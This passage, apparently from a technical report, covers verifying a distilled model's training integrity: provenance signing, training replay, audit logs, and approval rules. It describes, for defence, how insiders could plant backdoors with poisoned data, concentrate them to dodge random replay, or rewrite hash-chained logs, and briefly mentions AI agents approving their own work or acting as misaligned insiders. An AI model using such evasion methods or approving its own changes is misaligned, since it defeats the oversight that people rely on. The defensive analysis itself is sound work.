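1. The laboratory signs the release weights `31d8` as a single opaque artefact.
2. It also links that signature to those of the checkpoint, the teacher and the other files that the student depends on.
3. It publishes structured records like the ones above, and programs enforce rules on them, such as rejecting any student whose teacher isn't on an approved list.

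Suppliers will often be at different levels. If the company that supplied the student's starting weights only signs its files, the trail ends at `72cd`. CoSAI recommends falling back on whatever checks remain possible. This keeps the pipeline running, but can leave a strict laboratory dependent on a supplier that documents very little.

The standard tools don't yet cover the higher levels. In June 2025 OpenSSF was working with CoSAI to add training data sources, hardware and other details to its signature format. CoSAI's paper that September still listed signed provenance as a future feature of the signing library.

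### Bills of materials and model cards

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. SPDX, an international standard, and CycloneDX are two formats for such lists. Versions for AI add datasets, models and training processes. Tan and colleagues would use CycloneDX for the details a user needs at release, such as the file format, any embedded code and the results of security scans.

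People mostly use these lists to find known vulnerabilities and check licences. If somebody discovers a flaw in a tokenizer library, a company can search its lists for every model that uses that library. SLSA's developers considered the existing list formats a poor fit for build records. Build records describe a process in less detail, but they come from the platform that ran it. The two can be used together, because a provenance record can show how somebody made the list.

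A model card is a document, written mainly for people, that describes a model's purpose, test results and limits.

| Document | What a program can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance record | The signature, the links between records, and the digest of every file the laboratory kept | Whether the steps happened as described and the list of inputs is complete |
| Bill of materials | The format, missing entries, and listed packages with known flaws or unsuitable licences | Whether the list is complete |
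| Model card | Its own digest and signature, if it has them | Nearly all of its content |

CoSAI suggests including the model card in the signed statement. This would stop somebody attaching a flattering card to a different model, but a program still couldn't verify a claim such as "we removed harmful examples".

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Most providers must also keep technical documentation that regulators can request. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifically mentions distillation as something people should be able to learn about from a summary.

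Two sections of the summary matter for a distilled model. In the European Commission's (2025) template, a provider that modified or fine-tuned a model already on the EU market names that model and links to its summary under "Model dependencies". Under synthetic data, the provider names any general-purpose models on the market that generated training data. For other models that did so, including its own internal ones, it gives some information about the model. This includes a general description of the model's training data if that data is known and people need the description to exercise their rights. The invented laboratory might therefore list the student's starting model under "Model dependencies" and the teacher under synthetic data.

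The summary doesn't have to include digests, settings or the exact mix of sources, and it gives the amount of data only in three very broad ranges. A company that fine-tunes the student and becomes the provider of the result describes only the data it added, so readers would have to follow model names from one summary to the next. The same name can cover several versions of the weights.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 2 July, shows how little a provenance record can reveal. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Google says that Gemini 3 Pro isn't a modification of an earlier model, but for the later members, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it only repeats the "based on" wording from its model cards. As sources of synthetic data, Google lists the "externally available Gemini 3 family of models" and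 says it "may" also use fine-tuned internal models and models that aren't general-purpose.

These answers would fit a Flash-Lite that learned from Gemini 3 Pro's text, but they would fit equally well if Flash had written the text or if Flash-Lite had trained on very little of it. The summary makes distillation within the family somewhat more plausible than the model cards did, but it doesn't identify any particular model's teacher.

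Other providers' summaries are often no better. By December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these documents, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to lack one. On a scale from A+ to F, it gave Gemini 3 Pro's summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, while summaries for models from the small French developer Pleias got an A+ for both. AIAL lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing a summary, but this may be too harsh, because Google's family summary names the model and the template allows one summary to cover several models.

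The EU's AI Office can demand corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives companies a reason to be truthful. But the Office doesn't check whether particular works were in the training data, and the summary contains no digest that others could use to check it against the files.

### When the signer is lying

A provenance record can be complete and consistent even when its most important entry, the teacher's identity, is false. Suppose the laboratory secretly collected its 10 million answers from a competitor's model. It saves them as the raw answers `c87e` and signs a generation record that names its own teacher, `a3f1`. Both files exist and have the right digests. The filter, training and conversion records are accurate, and every link works.

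SLSA is designed to protect users against dishonest employees of a producer they trust, but not against a producer that sets out to deceive them. It also assumes that the build platform is honest, so an administrator who controls the training cluster could falsify a level 3 record without the laboratory's knowledge. Under CoSAI's scheme, users can place less trust in whoever made a false claim, but only after they discover that the claim is false.

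The laboratory can make it harder for its staff to falsify these records by splitting the signing between machines. If the teacher's server signs the generation record and the training cluster signs the training record, an insider has to compromise both or persuade a colleague to help. The laboratory controls both machines, so this doesn't protect outsiders if the laboratory itself lies. They need evidence beyond its signatures, which they could get by using the named teacher to score a sample of the stored answers or by replaying part of the training.

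## Checking that the recorded training produced the weights

A training record can name the wrong data or leave out a file, and every digest in it will still match. Replay tests the record against the weights. Somebody other than the trainer loads a saved checkpoint, runs the next few steps from the recorded inputs and sees whether they lead to the next checkpoint. For the invented student, this could work as follows:

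1. Before training starts, the laboratory records digests of the starting weights, data and code, along with the random seed that sets the order of the examples.
2. The training program divides the 20,000 steps into 10,000 segments of two steps each. At the start and end of every segment, it records a digest of the weights and of the optimiser state, the running averages that help determine the size of the next change.
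3. Once the digests are in a log that the trainer can't alter, a random draw picks the segments to check.
4. A verifier with a separate machine loads the state from the start of each chosen segment, runs the two steps and compares the result with the recorded end.

The segments to check have to be drawn at random after the digests are fixed, because a trainer who knew which segments the verifier would check could train honestly in those and do anything in the others. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) suggest basing the draw on a number that nobody can know in advance, such as the digest of the next block in a public blockchain.

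*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this approach to settle who owns a model and to check untrusted machines that share a training job. Ordinary training involves many random choices, which makes its path from checkpoint to checkpoint hard to guess. The paper argued that forging such a path would take at least as much computation as training the model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers constructed false logs that passed the check with less computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making the approach resistant to attack and usable on large models as unsolved problems.

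Even if the original guarantee held, it would be too weak to rely on for a release. Making forgery expensive deters someone who wants credit for a model without paying to train it, but not a saboteur inside the laboratory, who can run the whole job at the laboratory's expense and change only one part of it.

### Why the same inputs can give different weights

Two honest runs of the same segment can end with slightly different weights. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. One common 16-bit format has no odd whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 2,048, 1 and 1 in this format gives two different answers:

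$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 \qquad\qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050$$

On the left, the computer rounds 2,049 down to 2,048 twice. On the right, it adds the two small numbers first, and their sum is large enough not to be lost in rounding.

A neural network adds up thousands of products for each of its outputs. A GPU splits such a sum into parts and combines them in an order that depends on its design, while an ordinary processor may add the numbers one by one. The order affects rounding, so the same training can produce different weights on different hardware. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of such differences. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Different makers' random number generators give different sequences from the same seed, and changing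 the number of GPUs can change the order of the training examples. Many training programs have a deterministic mode, but it only makes results repeatable on the same machine.

A single different bit changes the digest, so a verifier using different hardware would reject weights that were trained exactly as recorded. The laboratory can either make the results identical across hardware or accept results that are close enough.

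### Removing the differences

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that does every calculation in the same order on any supported chip. They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a digest for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits. The replay does each of the 48 original GPUs' share of the work, one after another.

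At the reported speeds, a single GPU of the same type would need about 15 minutes to replay one typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run. The proposal is therefore to have many volunteers each check a few steps.

Making exact replay possible also slows down the original training. Donaghy and colleagues report that training takes about five times as long as with well-optimised ordinary software, not counting the time spent computing digests. With a digest at every step, as in the actual run, their figures imply a factor of nearly seven, since the training took 27.8 days and would have taken about four with ordinary software. They expect to remove most of the hashing delay by computing the digests on the GPUs. The slowdown also limited the model, which trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and averaged 25.4 on benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B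 averaged 31.9.

### Accepting results that are close enough

A tolerance lets the laboratory use ordinary, faster software, but it can also let faked training pass. Nguyen and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the replayed and recorded weights at the end of a segment, relative to how far the weights had moved during it. They set the tolerance from honest replays. For their image classifier, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the GPU's results varied widely. In one test, the trainer had stopped partway through a segment and faked the last 15 of its 50 steps. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

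*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights, because training software often scales or clips a gradient before it changes the weights, which can hide a deviation. The system is for a company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The verifier replays an interval of the training, then computes the gradient on the same examples at both the replayed weights and the provider's weights. It also compares the spread of differences across all the weights it checks, since a single overall distance can miss a large change in a few of them. Su and colleagues set the limits on acceptable differences from honest replays on ten types of GPU, then tripled them.

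In a test of OVIG's limits, a simulated provider added a small push towards chosen wrong answers, as large as the check allowed. Without any check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. Under OVIG it changed none, even when the verifier compared results only every 2,000 steps. A distance check like the one in *Proof-of-Learning* also stopped the attack when it compared every step, but when it compared only every 2,000 steps, the attack changed every targeted answer. Ordinary tests would be a poor substitute for replay because they could miss the attack. In a separate experiment, it succeeded on all ten targets while overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a point.

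OVIG can miss a deviation that hardly affects the gradients, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser state. Its limits come from experiments, so a laboratory would have to measure them again after a major change of model, software or hardware.

### How many segments to check

If 1% of the student's 10,000 segments are false, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss them is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it is 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

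| False segments | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 30 |

The 300 checks can detect a trainer who skipped or faked much of the work, while repeating only 3% of the student's training. They are weak evidence that no insider changed a single segment. To rule that out, the verifier would have to replay nearly all of the training.

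A tampered dataset can fall anywhere between these cases. Suppose the training job also read 250 poisoned answers from a file that its record omits. If the answers were spread over 250 segments, 300 checks would almost certainly include at least one of those segments, and replaying it without the poisoned answers would give different weights. If the insider put all 250 into a single training step, the chance of checking the affected segment would fall to 3%. It's unclear whether poisoned answers concentrated in one step would plant a backdoor as reliably.

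Replay also takes a lot of storage. Open-1B used 2 bytes for each weight and 8 for its optimiser state. At that rate, each saved state of the student would take 80 GB, and 10,000 of them would take 800 TB. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by drawing the segments to check at the end of each epoch, or pass through the data, and letting the trainer delete the states saved for the others. But a trainer who knows that there will be exactly 300 checks also knows, after the 300th, that the rest of the training won't be checked. They suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, here 3%, so that the trainer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. The laboratory would then keep about 24 TB of starting states.

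### Checking every join

A training record can pass random replay even if its segments don't belong together. A trainer could honestly record segments from one run and release a model from another. To prevent this, a program can confirm that each segment's end digest matches the next one's start, that the first segment begins with the recorded starting weights, and that the last ends with the final checkpoint. This takes about 10,000 comparisons of short digests and no training. It would always catch someone who edited the saved checkpoint from step 12,000 before the job resumed, because the digest at loading would differ from the one at saving. This check would not catch an edit made inside a segment.

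The laboratory could also check how far the weights moved in each segment. With Adam, a common optimiser, one step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which is 0.00001 here. To move one weight by 0.01, an insider would have to make a jump about 500 times too large for a two-step segment, or spread the change over some 500 segments, in which case replaying randomly chosen segments would almost certainly expose it. This check wouldn't catch training on poisoned answers, which can produce changes of normal size, or tiny edits to a very large number of weights. The laboratory would have to run it before the trainer deleted the checkpoints.

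In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) link each update to the next with a fingerprint of the weights. Their program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the results, which is fast enough to do at every update. They prove that an edit to only a few weights always changes the fingerprint. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the check caught every altered version they report.

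The program also replays a random 1% of updates during training. In experiments, this caught poisoned data almost every time, at doses that earlier research had found effective. But the poison in those experiments was spread evenly over the run, and an attacker who put it all into one update would have a 99% chance of avoiding replay.

The checking program runs on the trainer's own machine. Its code is scrambled to make it hard to understand or change, and the method relies on the assumption that the trainer can't forge the program's output. Determined attackers have often broken this kind of protection, so a laboratory worried about its own administrators should run the replays on a machine those administrators don't control.

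### Proving training without showing the data

A verifier who replays training has to see the weights and the data, which a laboratory may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof would let the laboratory prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports such proofs for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by learning only a small correction to the weights. Producing the proof took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds for each training step with 2,048 tokens, while checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. Those times appear to be for a single passage. If so, since each of the invented student's steps has 244 times as many tokens, proving all 20,000 steps one after another would take between 2.6 and 4.8 years, and would cover only a LoRA correction. The method also replaces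 some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a single forward pass through the model instead of every training step, so the proof takes no longer for a long training run than for a short one. It works on models with about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest earlier system in its comparison. However, it certifies only the outcome of training, so it can't substitute for replaying the run when a laboratory needs to know whether somebody interfered at a particular step.

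| System | What the verifier checks | Largest training reported | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | Exact results of single steps | 1.61 billion weights | About 5 times the training cost, or nearly 7 with digests | Enough people replay enough steps |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | A fingerprint at every update and a replay of 1% | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The trainer can't forge the checking program |
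| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Gradients after random intervals | 24.9 million weights in a larger model, for the cost estimate | 14.3% more computation with 5% checked | Most verifiers are honest and a financial penalty deters cheating |
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | Weights after random segments, and training statistics | 0.5 million weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | The verifier is honest and the draw is unpredictable |
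| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | A proof covering every step | LoRA corrections only | 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step | The approximations are accurate enough |

The computing requirements aren't directly comparable. OVIG's figure is an estimate for a million-step run with five verifiers. Most of SciCheck's computation is a full training run that the verifier does itself to judge the statistics and set the tolerance, while replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

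OVIG's penalty also deters some attackers better than others. Su and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the intervals are checked, a deposit of about $493 would make cheating unprofitable in their example. That deposit may deter a provider trying to save on computing, but it wouldn't deter a government that wanted a backdoor in the student.

For the invented laboratory, checking every join and replaying a random 3% of segments on a separate cluster seems the most practical choice. If the cluster used the same GPUs and software as the original, deterministic mode might allow an exact comparison without Gensyn's slowdown.

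### What a distilled model adds

Training is easiest to replay when the student learns from stored text. The verifier needs the 40 GB file of kept answers, the seed that sets their order and the student's saved states, but not the teacher. A successful replay would show that the answers produced the weights. The verifier must also replay the generation step to find out whether the answers came from the named teacher.

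Even the right teacher may not generate the same answers again, because different machines can compute slightly different probabilities for the same word. Suppose the program writes "mat" if its random number is below the probability of "mat", and the random number is 0.65722. A machine that computed the probability as 0.65723 would write "mat", but one that computed 0.65721 would write a different word, which could change the rest of the answer.

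The verifier can instead give the stored answer to the teacher and check each token separately, using the recorded random numbers. An occasional mismatch close to a boundary would be normal and wouldn't affect later tokens, because the verifier continues from the stored text. Frequent mismatches would suggest another model, or the right teacher with a hidden instruction, which the teacher's probabilities alone might not reveal. Checking 1% of the 10 million answers this way would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than five times as many as replaying 3% of the student's training.

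For logit matching, the verifier also needs the teacher's scores. The laboratory can either store them, which would take 2,000 TB for the student's 10 billion tokens, or run the teacher again during the replay, which would take nearly 17 times as much computation as the student's part.

On-policy distillation also requires the student's own samples. The laboratory has to save them during training, as DeepSeek already does so that it can resume interrupted jobs. The text takes up little space, but a verifier shouldn't trust it unchecked, because an insider could replace the student's answers with ones chosen to plant a backdoor. The verifier has to confirm that the student checkpoint would have produced the saved tokens, then run the teacher on them and repeat the update. A laboratory that used more than ten teachers, as DeepSeek did for V4, would have to keep the exact weights of every one.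 The experiments with Open-1B, Training Witnesses, OVIG and SciCheck all used fixed datasets, so their overheads don't include this work.

### Why poisoned data still passes

Like a file check, replay can't detect poisoned answers that were already in the dataset when the laboratory recorded its digest. Even a perfect replay of all 20,000 steps would pass, because it would use the same answers and produce the same backdoored weights. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases.

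Replay forces the attacker to leave the poisoned answers in the stored data or risk a mismatch. If the laboratory later learns what those answers look like, it can search the stored data for them and find out which checkpoints they affected. Without replay, the laboratory couldn't rule out that the training job had read other data.

### Use by frontier developers

None of these papers reports a test on a frontier developer's training run. Donaghy and colleagues describe Open-1B as the first fully auditable open-source language model. If they are right, no frontier developer had released an open model before then whose training outsiders could replay exactly. Developers may replay parts of their training privately, and would have little reason to announce it.

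Outside verifiers would also need a place to re-run the training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss letting one country re-run parts of another's declared training in a data centre that both trust, which they call "a tall order". They judged that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. A laboratory can check its own release more easily, because a second team can do the replay in-house without showing the weights or data to outsiders. That team would need its own machines and its own copy of the digests, so that whoever controls the training cluster can't also control the replay's result.

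## Audit logs and release approval

Replay can show that a checkpoint doesn't follow from its recorded inputs, but not who changed it or whether anybody had approved the change. For that, the laboratory needs an audit log, a record of each action on an artefact, who or what performed it, and when. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that organisations often scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. It proposes a single log for both technical events and human decisions.

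### What the log has to record

| Event | Unauthorised change that the entry could expose |
|---|---|
| Reading a checkpoint or dataset | A training job used a file that its provenance record omits |
| Writing a checkpoint or dataset | Somebody replaced a file after the job had saved it |
| Changing a filter or training code | Somebody weakened the filter for an afternoon and then restored it |
| Launching a job | Somebody trained a replacement student that nobody had requested |
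| Converting weights | The 4-bit file came from the wrong checkpoint |
| Signing | Somebody signed a bundle that the reviewers never saw |
| Approving | The person who made a change also approved it |
| Overriding a control in an emergency | The exception stayed in force after the emergency |

A digest check at the end of the project would miss the weakened filter, because the right filter would be back in place by then.

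Each log entry needs to record who acted, when, the authority for the action, such as the number of an approved request, and the artefact's digest before and after the action. The "before" digest helps reveal missing entries. If one entry for the filter ends with the digest `19b4` and the next starts with a different one, somebody changed the filter in between without logging it.

Ojewale and colleagues' log format includes the actor and the time, but it identifies models and datasets by name, and digests can only go in a free-form field. The laboratory should make digests compulsory, because a swapped file can keep its name. Their demonstration software records training events through a few lines in the training script, which anyone who controls the script can delete. It would be safer to have the storage system log reads and writes, and the cluster's job manager log launches.

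### Making the log hard to rewrite

Somebody who has altered the weights may want to alter the log as well. A hash chain makes this easier to detect by including each entry's digest in the next entry. If *e_i* is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, the entry's digest is

$$d_i = H(e_i, d_{i-1})$$

Suppose an engineer converted the student without approval, using an emergency override. The log has four entries, again with invented digests:

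| Entry | What it records | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, training job saves checkpoint `4be7` | Start | `7a10` |
| 2 | 11:30, engineer converts `4be7` to `31d8` under an emergency override | `7a10` | `c3e5` |
| 3 | 14:15, two reviewers approve `31d8` | `c3e5` | `90bd` |
| 4 | 16:40, release program copies `31d8` to the servers | `90bd` | `1f62` |

The engineer later changes entry 2 to "under approved request 212". The new text has the digest `58d4`, so a program that recomputes the chain finds a mismatch with the stored `c3e5`. If the engineer also replaces the stored digest with `58d4`, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still gives `c3e5` as the previous digest. Correcting entry 3 changes its own digest to `06af`, which doesn't match the previous digest in entry 4. After the engineer corrects entry 4 too, its digest is `b771` and the program finds no mismatch.

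The chain alone therefore doesn't protect the log from somebody who can rewrite all of it, since recomputing a few digests takes almost no time. The remaining evidence is the original last digest, `1f62`. Anyone who saved that value where the engineer couldn't reach it can tell that the log has changed.

The auditor also needs the last digest to detect entries missing from the end. If the engineer deleted entries 3 and 4, the first two would still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues claim that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows where the log should end.

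Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured hash chaining at tens of microseconds per event. The software flagged every change in 2,000 randomised trials with four kinds of tampering, which Nakrani notes follows from the construction. The guarantee applies to a sealed log, so it holds only if an attacker cannot rebuild and reseal the chain.

Append-only storage can prevent logs from being rewritten. Banerjee and Aarne suggest drives that allow each piece of data to be written only once. The research organisation RAND sets out cumulative security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). At Level 2, logs are kept in a system that allows new entries but no edits. At Level 4, hardware enforces this, for example by sending the entries over a one-way link to a separate network, so that nobody on the main network can change them.

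The laboratory should also keep a copy of the log under different administrators, or at least send them the latest digest regularly. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep a signed log internally and periodically record its state with an outside service, without needing a public blockchain. If the laboratory did this every hour, an insider would have at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

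If a long log is stored as a hash tree, an auditor can check that its old entries are unchanged without rereading them all. Suppose the auditor saved the tree's root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The new root should be the hash of the old root joined with the digest for entries 5 to 8, so the auditor needs only that digest to check the first four entries. Auditors should also compare their saved roots with one another, because a dishonest administrator could show different logs to different people.

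### Comparing the log with the files

All these checks examine only the log, so they can pass while the weights are wrong. An administrator with direct access to the disks could replace the release weights without using the storage software. The log would contain no entry for the change, and its chain would be intact. Somebody has to compare the log with the files to find the replacement.

A reconciliation program can do this every night. It hashes every file in storage, looks up each digest in the log and reports anything that doesn't fit:

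| What the program finds | Possible mistake | Possible tampering |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint's digest appears in no logged write | Somebody restored a backup by hand | Somebody bypassed the storage software |
| The release digest differs from the approved one | An engineer uploaded an earlier conversion | Somebody replaced the weights after approval |
| A job read a file that its provenance record omits | The script still loads an old settings file | The student trained on hidden data |
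| The release came before its approval | A machine's clock was wrong | Somebody skipped the review |

Suppose the program hashes the checkpoint from step 18,000 and gets `e9c2`. The log shows only one write to that file, with the hash `4be7`, and the file still matched that hash the night before. The laboratory now knows that the file was changed within the last day, outside the logged route. It can hold the release, restore the `4be7` version from a clean copy and find out who had access to the disks.

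If the attacker restored the original before nightfall, the program would find nothing wrong. But if the conversion job had read the altered file in the meantime, and the storage system hashed each file as it was read, the log would show that the job had read `e9c2`. Hashing the 16 GB checkpoint at 1.2 GB per second, the unsharded speed in Sigstore's tests, would delay the job by about 13 seconds.

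Logging the job's file reads would also expose an unlisted file of 250 poisoned answers, even if the job used them all in one step that random replay missed. The insider could avoid detection by hiding the answers in the container image or downloading them from the internet, so the laboratory would also have to inspect the image and block the job's outside connections.

At the same hashing speed, the nightly comparison would take about 17 minutes for the teacher, the student's starting weights and checkpoints, the stored answers and the release. It could run automatically, but somebody has to investigate its reports. If nobody does, or if the laboratory never runs the comparison, the log can help reconstruct a swap only after someone has discovered it another way.

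### Approval by more than one person

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise a model before it goes into production and that someone independently confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. The log should show who approved the model, what tests they ran and how they expected it to behave. In the invented release, the log entry should also give the approved digest, `31d8`.

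Approval at the end comes too late to keep poisoned data out of training, so Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to authorise changes to datasets and filters. At level 3, RAND similarly requires at least two people to approve updates to code that can affect the security of the weights. Nobody may be able to bypass this rule, for example through a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. At level 4, at least 24 hours must pass between proposal and approval, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

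The laboratory should also separate training from release signing. The training program can sign checkpoints with its own key, but the release program should accept only a different key, which training staff can't use. Reviewers should be able to read and test the weights but not change them. The people who maintain the log shouldn't be able to change the weights either, or they could alter a file and hide the log entry. An engineer who tampered with the student would then need a colleague's help or control of a second account.

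A second approval adds little if the second reviewer relies on the first. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a flaw and they work independently, both will miss it 9% of the time. If the second only reads the first's report, the chance that both miss it stays close to 30%. To keep the reviews more independent, one reviewer could repeat the conversion while the other tests the result.

### Separate identities for AI agents

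Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to repair the data filter, and the agent works through the engineer's account. If the filter later turns out to be weaker, investigators won't know which of them made the change, because it will be logged under the engineer's name. The agent could also use the engineer's approval rights to approve its own work.

RAND forbids people to share accounts even at level 1, and the same rule makes sense for agents. Each agent should get its own identity for each task, with permissions that expire when the task ends. The log should link that identity to the model version, the task and the person who launched it. If the laboratory later learned that one version was misaligned, it could list every file that agents running on that version had changed.

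Agents also complicate the two-person rule. If an engineer has one agent write a change and another review it, only one person has taken part, and two copies of the same model may well overlook the same flaw. A laboratory with thousands of agents can't have people approve every action, but it could require two people to approve the few that affect a release, such as changing the filter, replacing an approved checkpoint or signing the bundle.

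### Measures against theft that also protect integrity

RAND wrote its security levels to prevent theft and treats the integrity of models as outside their scope. Several of its measures help with both:

| RAND's measure | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Uneditable log of access to the weights (level 2) | Shows who could have copied them | Shows who could have changed them |
| Regular searches for stray copies (level 2) | Finds poorly guarded copies | Finds files that somebody could slip into a release |
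| Two-person approval of sensitive code (level 3) | One engineer can't add code that exports the weights | One engineer can't add code that edits them |
| Frequent comparison of security software with a read-only "gold image" (level 3) | Reveals weakened protection | Works for weights too if the laboratory adds them to the comparison |
| Limits on outgoing data (levels 3 and 4) | Make it slow to copy a large model out | Almost no effect |

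RAND points out that laboratories could extend the gold-image check to protect integrity more broadly. Limits on outgoing data don't help in the same way, because an edit to the weights is incoming data and can be tiny. For example, one row of the student's output table takes up about 8 KB at 16 bits per weight.

Distillation makes those limits on outbound data less effective, even against theft. In RAND's example, a server is allowed to send out 400 KB per hour. At that rate, copying the 800 GB teacher would take over 200 years, but copying the 4 GB student would take about 14 months. RAND warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

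Encryption hides weights from thieves and can also help protect them from tampering. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists it among the measures that help preserve the integrity of deployed weights. But it reliably reveals alterations only if it includes an authentication code, a short value that depends on both the data and a secret key. Encryption also can't stop an insider whose program already has permission to decrypt the weights and save new ones.

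Protecting the weights from theft can also conflict with verifying their integrity. At level 3, RAND wants weights kept in only a few central locations, because each extra copy is another target for thieves. But integrity checks benefit from extra copies, including clean backups and the 24 TB of saved states that replay might need. The laboratory would have to guard those copies as closely as the release itself. It would also have to decide much of this trade-off on its own, because Banerjee and Aarne know of no integrity framework comparable to RAND's. RAND's later extension, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the theft of research know-how.

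### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published the most specific plans. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It would use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". These records would cover much of what an audit log needs, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the roadmap how it would protect them from rewriting or compare them with stored weights. It leaves some details out of the public version to avoid helping attackers, so it may already have such controls.

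Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. *Previous goals* explains that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training. While building the prototype, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic, which revealed one very rare and harmless integrity fault. This is encouraging, but Anthropic hasn't published how often the prototype would miss altered weights or raise a false alarm.

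These goals are voluntary, and Anthropic can revise them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the wider policy behind the roadmap, argues that the company can change the contents at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust Anthropic.

OpenAI's public statement on the subject is older and less detailed. In October 2023 it was investing in insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights and shared those weights only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement covered keeping the weights secret, but not how OpenAI would detect a change to them or how many people had to approve a release.

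### What the audit laws require

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

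Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a developer's published safety framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights "against unauthorized modification or transfer" and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework. The auditor must get access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). These should include audit logs if the framework relies on them. But a compliance audit may show only that a developer follows its own framework. If the framework requires a log but doesn't require comparing it with the files, a developer could pass the audit without ever making that comparison.

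Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists unauthorised modification of weights as a critical safety incident but does not mention California's requirement of death or injury. If Illinois has no such requirement, a swapped checkpoint would count as an incident even if the laboratory caught it before release. Anthropic's proposed definition does not require injury, but it covers only deliberate and malicious changes, and a mismatched digest is rarely enough to show that a change was malicious.

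California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Under laws signed in September 2026, auditors will have to register from 2029 and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Separation of duties applies to them too, so they may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. A later executive order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

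New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to address the security of model weights in their frameworks but doesn't require an outside audit. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the Act's threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ training operations. The invented teacher used about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so neither it nor the student would count as a frontier model. A larger developer's teacher could exceed the threshold while its student stayed below it, unless regulators counted the teacher's computation towards the student's total.

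### What the controls cost

The log takes up little space. At 1 KB per entry, recording all 20,000 training steps would take 20 MB, and recording a billion agent actions a month would take 1 TB a month. Keeping the artefacts that the entries refer to takes far more space. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, gradients, optimiser state and data at every step, and expect major storage bottlenecks. Saving just the student's weights and optimiser state at every step would take 1,600 TB. The laboratory can instead log a digest at each step and keep only the states it needs for replay.

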